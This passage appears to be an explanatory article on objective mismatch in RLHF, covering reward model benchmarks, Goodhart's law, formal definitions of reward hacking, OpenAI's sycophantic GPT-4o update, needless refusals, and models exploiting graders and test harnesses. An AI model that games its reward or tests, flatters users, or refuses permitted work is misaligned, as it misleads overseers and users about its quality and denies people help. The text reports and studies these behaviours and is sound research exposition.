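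They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. One reward model ranked every answer as ArmoRM did but squeezed the scores together, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. It improved the policy significantly more slowly than ordinary reward models with variances of 0.314 to 0.630, although those got only 59–66% of pairs right on the policy's own answers. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy reward model worked better than training on the true reward.

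After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of the two measures had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy doesn't support a general conclusion, because the comparison was small and included a perfectly accurate model with low reward variance that Razin and colleagues built to make their point. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because gains from the imperfect proxies leveled off sooner and could reverse.

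High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the greatest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a leaderboard can't show because it gives each reward model a single rank.

Best-of-n sampling is different because it depends only on which answer the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever its reward variance. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results.

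### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, again including Lambert, built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), and checked it against both uses. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users. Many earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests that developers run on finished models, so a correlation with those tests could come partly from the shared prompts.

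Outside the ties domain, RewardBench 2 requires the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. They suggest this may be a sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

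The ties domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8 and "brown" 1.0. The model passes because the gap of 1.8 is larger than the spread of 0.2. If "green" drops to 1.2, the order is still correct, but the spread of 1.8 is larger than the gap of 0.2. Training on such scores would do more to make the policy always answer "red" than to stop it from answering "brown". This test covers some of what pairwise accuracy leaves out, but it makes up only a sixth of the final score.

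To test best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and chat. The researchers chose the fairly weak Tulu model because stronger models got more of the 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between and made the results less informative. So the correlation may be lower for the strong models that developers deploy.

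They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before PPO, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Some of the results are below. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
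| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had training prompts similar to those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results were all between 59.5 and 60.7, so a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. Very low scores were a warning, though, because the three reward models trained on reversed labels scored 42 or less and produced clearly worse policies than the nine did.

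Of the 17 reward models, those built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy under PPO. Llama 8B Instruct and the Tulu models descend from the same base model, but Meta and the Allen Institute trained them differently after that. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share the policy's lineage. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Reward models that shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on Skywork's preference data also did worse, though by less.

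Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters, but their results narrow the possibilities. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the best-of-16 answers, which came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, so they could rank the policy's early answers well. The trouble more likely comes from the spread of their scores, as Razin and colleagues' theory would suggest, or from errors on the new kinds of answers that the policy writes as it changes. The study included only three Llama-based reward models and one policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

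These results also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. Wen and colleagues deliberately varied label noise and found a positive relation, while Frick and colleagues compared only strong reward models from different developers and found a negative one. Accuracy can separate broken reward models from sound ones and still fail to rank the sound ones. Other benchmarks would not have avoided the problem, since the Llama-based models also scored high on the first RewardBench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and RM-Bench.

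### What accuracy benchmarks are good for

A developer who needs a reward model for best-of-n sampling can reasonably start with the RewardBench 2 ranking. The domain scores are also useful, since the mathematics score predicted best-of-n results in mathematics and coding especially well. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, so the benchmark is also a quick way to catch a failed training run before using far more compute on PPO.

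Accuracy benchmarks also expose specific faults that a developer can fix. A reward model that Malik and colleagues built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 76.1 on RewardBench 2 but scored only 41.9 on precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A policy trained on this reward model would get an unreliable signal about whether it had followed such an instruction. The Safety section of the first RewardBench can reveal a reward model's preference for needless refusals before any policy learns it.

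For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers train a reward model to fit their own policy instead of simply downloading the highest-scoring one. Developers would still use the recipe behind that model, including its data and training settings.

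## What the idea adds to Goodhart's law, and how it has been received

Papers on RLHF often mention objective mismatch, Goodhart's law, overoptimization and reward hacking together, but the four terms refer to different kinds of thing. Suppose a reward model has learned from its training data that longer answers are usually better.

| Term | Kind of thing | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective mismatch | A condition of the training process | The developer takes a rising score as proof of better answers, though the score partly measures length |
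| Goodhart's law | A claim about optimization pressure | Training for a higher score will weaken the link between score and quality |
| Overoptimization | A measured outcome | Judges find that answers improve and then get worse while the score keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | A behavior | The policy pads its answers |

Objective mismatch can exist before training begins, and it may do no harm if the developer stops training early enough. A policy can also hack its reward without being overoptimized, by padding some answers while the average quality of its answers is still rising.

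Goodhart's law is the broadest of the four, since it applies to people as well as programs. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for its Llama 4 Maverick model. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of an online RLHF course that the leaderboard version was an experimental one tuned for Arena voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model later ranked far lower.

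Lambert also separates overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets high scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer reflect what users want. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

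### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

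Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it alone. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

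Even the safer proxy can fail when a robot acts randomly. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the value to the owner. The second scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the less valuable robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every imperfect proxy has the same problem. Across all randomized policies, an unhackable proxy must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The argument is easiest to follow for mixtures that choose at random, at the start, between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Each mixture follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy has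 the same value as the mixture with some particular λ. If the two rewards give different values of λ for a policy, a mixture halfway between them beats that policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which makes the proxy hackable. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every policy the same λ as the true reward does, and so rank the policies in the same order.

Considering only policies that already earn nearly the highest reward does not avoid the problem. Considering only a finite set of policies does, because some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. But this helps little with language models, which sample words from probabilities that training can adjust continuously.

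Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that make it so. For example, an agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend validating a policy before deploying it. Such validation depends on the downstream tests that Lambert and Calandra consider incomplete.

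*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward over the behavior of a base policy, such as the starting model in RLHF. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than the one from 2022.

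In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars regulate simulated traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving. But cars trained only on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

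This definition closely matches Lambert and Calandra's concern that a reward model can agree well with people about the starting model's answers but stop agreeing once training has changed those answers. However, the definition counts a policy as hacking its reward only if quality falls below the starting level. A policy whose quality has passed its peak but is still above that level is overoptimized, but it isn't reward hacking by this definition.

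Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much of a proxy gain is real:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when the new policy favors answers that the base policy almost never gives. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain.

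They therefore recommend a chi-squared penalty in place of the usual KL penalty. In their RLHF test, which also used a gold model, training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it from 16.37 to 16.94, and training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so for language models the recommendation rests more on theory than on this result.

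### Is objective mismatch only a new name?

A skeptic could say that Lambert and Calandra renamed Goodhart's law and tested nothing. They never mention the law, and Gao and colleagues had measured its effect on reward models a year earlier. Lambert's later textbook chapter strengthens the objection by describing overoptimization as a training metric that ends up mismatched from the evaluations of interest, which is nearly the 2023 definition of objective mismatch. The idea is also so broad that it is hard to test. Lambert and Calandra say that it covers both "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization", which other researchers had proposed as separate explanations for failures of safety training.

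The best reply starts from the fact that human annotators' labels can differ from what people actually want. The gold-model experiment left this problem out because the same gold model labeled the comparisons and judged the results, so the labels were correct by construction. Gao and colleagues call the problem a further source of overoptimization and say that omitting it is the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

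An earlier Anthropic experiment, which Lambert describes, has a similar limit. Researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. The policy's scores from the two models eventually diverged. But a mistake that annotators made throughout the data would have raised both scores, so comparing the scores could not reveal it.

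A gold model is also more consistent than human judgement. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert notes that people's preferences change over time, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits all three choices, so even the best reward model gets one of the three pairs wrong. A gold model's preferences cannot be circular, because it gives each answer a single score.

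As part of the mismatch argument, Lambert and Calandra ask whether the reward signal suits the intended use of the final model. They point in particular to how developers collect preference data.

Mismatch can also arise when nothing exploits the metric. The dynamics models of 2020 could gain likelihood on states that never came up in the task, and Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model trained its policy slowly because its scores were so close together.

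A broad reading of Goodhart's law can cover some of these cases. Human labels are also a proxy, and the regressional form of the law applies whenever people select by an inexact measure, even if no one games it. Objective mismatch therefore adds little to the theory of why proxies fail. It is more useful as a guide to where developers should measure, because it treats the reward model, the policy and the evaluation as separate places where an assumption can be wrong. The complaint that the 2023 paper lacks experiments still holds, since the measurements on language models came from other work.

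### The GPT-4o episode

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

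OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

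Lambert blames the ratings more than OpenAI does. He says they overpowered the primary rewards, and suggests that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to raise. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines discourage it. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

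The clearest failure was in the link between reward and evaluation. The new reward signal could favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI had no release test that would show how much more sycophantic the model had become. The link between policy and evaluation also failed. OpenAI's user trials include thumbs ratings as a measure, so similar user approval served as both a reward and a test of the result. Lambert and Calandra had warned that rewards and evaluations can contaminate each other in this way.

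The link between reward and policy is harder to judge. The policy seems to have learned what the combined signals rewarded, which was the wrong thing. OpenAI published no record of how quality changed during training, so it is unclear whether stopping earlier would have produced a better model. Lambert's description of the episode as overoptimization is plausible but unproven.

The episode also exposes a weakness in the 2023 definition, which concerns only whether evaluations track the reward. At OpenAI, most of the evaluations looked as good as the reward signals, but neither captured what the company wanted. Lambert and Calandra's point about incomplete evaluations fits the episode better. The remedies OpenAI announced would address this gap by adding sycophancy tests to the release process and blocking a launch on qualitative signs of trouble even when the metrics look good.

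### Reception and Lambert's later views

Lambert and Calandra posted their paper on October 31, 2023, and revised it on February 2, 2024. No published rebuttal is known, but this is weak evidence that other researchers agree, since few of the paper's claims are precise enough to refute.

Some citations are only passing mentions. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, list objective mismatch alongside overoptimization, Goodhart effects and reward hacking, and do not discuss it separately. Their own work nevertheless takes up a problem that the 2023 paper raised, which is how to tell whether a higher score will bring better results. They estimate the human gain from a small amount of optimization as

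gain ≈ A√K + BK,

where K is the KL divergence in nats. A depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with human ratings, and B describes how the gain bends as optimization concentrates on high-scoring answers. The formula has the same shape as the best-of-n law of Gao and colleagues, but its coefficients come from human ratings collected before any optimization.

Two proxies can have the same A and still differ in value. In an invented example with A = 0.5, the gain at K = 0.1 is about 0.21 if B = 0.5 and about 0.11 if B = −0.5. In tests on human-rated summaries, translations and stories, Choi and colleagues found that both coefficients together predicted the gain on unseen items better than A alone. They tested the formula only up to 0.1 nats, far below the divergences at which overoptimization usually appears. When they trained a policy with DPO, the gain was about half what the idealized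 calculation gave for the same divergence.

Lambert has continued to use the idea, and *Lecture 8* presents objective mismatch as a recurring way to think about post-training. It calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy stands in for how well a reward model will train a policy, and the reward model stands in for what people want. The benchmark results support this description, since sound reward models with very different accuracy scores produced almost equally good policies.

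Lambert has moved away from the 2023 paper on other points, in writing and lectures where he speaks for himself and not for Calandra. In the textbook chapter, he calls overoptimization a problem that RLHF "can never fully solve". The 2023 paper said that RLHF's potential benefits depended on solving objective mismatch, which includes overoptimization. Taken literally, the two claims mean that RLHF can never deliver those benefits. Yet Lambert now describes preference training as central to modern post-training and reports that it improved mathematics, coding and instruction following in the Tulu 3 models. The 2023 thesis is easier to defend if "solving" means reducing the mismatch enough for a particular use.

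Lambert has also changed his explanation of needless refusals. The 2023 paper blamed reward models for Llama 2's refusals, but Lambert now considers it inaccurate to blame the training method. The textbook attributes the refusals to the balance developers sought between safety and other abilities in their data guidelines, and to deployment settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In *Lecture 9*, Lambert adds that the refusals came from an overly cautious period and soon faded.

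If developers asked annotators to favor refusals, the reward model may have learned the labels correctly and the policy may have followed it. The refusals would then be poor evidence that the policy exploited an error in the reward model, though they could still be evidence of a gap between the developers' guidelines and what users needed. Lambert offers no experiment to separate these explanations, but refusals declined while RLHF remained in use, which suggests that RLHF alone did not cause them.

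### The forecast about prompting

Lambert and Calandra predicted that solving objective mismatch would remove the need for prompts such as "think step by step". Reasoning models now write out intermediate steps without being asked, so that phrase is much less useful. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a result with the known solution or running tests on code.

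This partly fits the forecast. On a mathematics problem with a known answer, the training reward and the evaluation can be almost the same measure, so little mismatch is possible. Lambert and Calandra had listed code execution and unit tests among the early solutions to the problem of specifying rewards. But the mismatch remains in training on human preferences, and the phrase stopped being necessary anyway, so the need for it was a poor sign of mismatch in RLHF.

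Checkable rewards are also proxies, since a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Lambert reports that models now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the reward hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* found cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test measures only behavior, so it doesn't show what in training caused the cheating.
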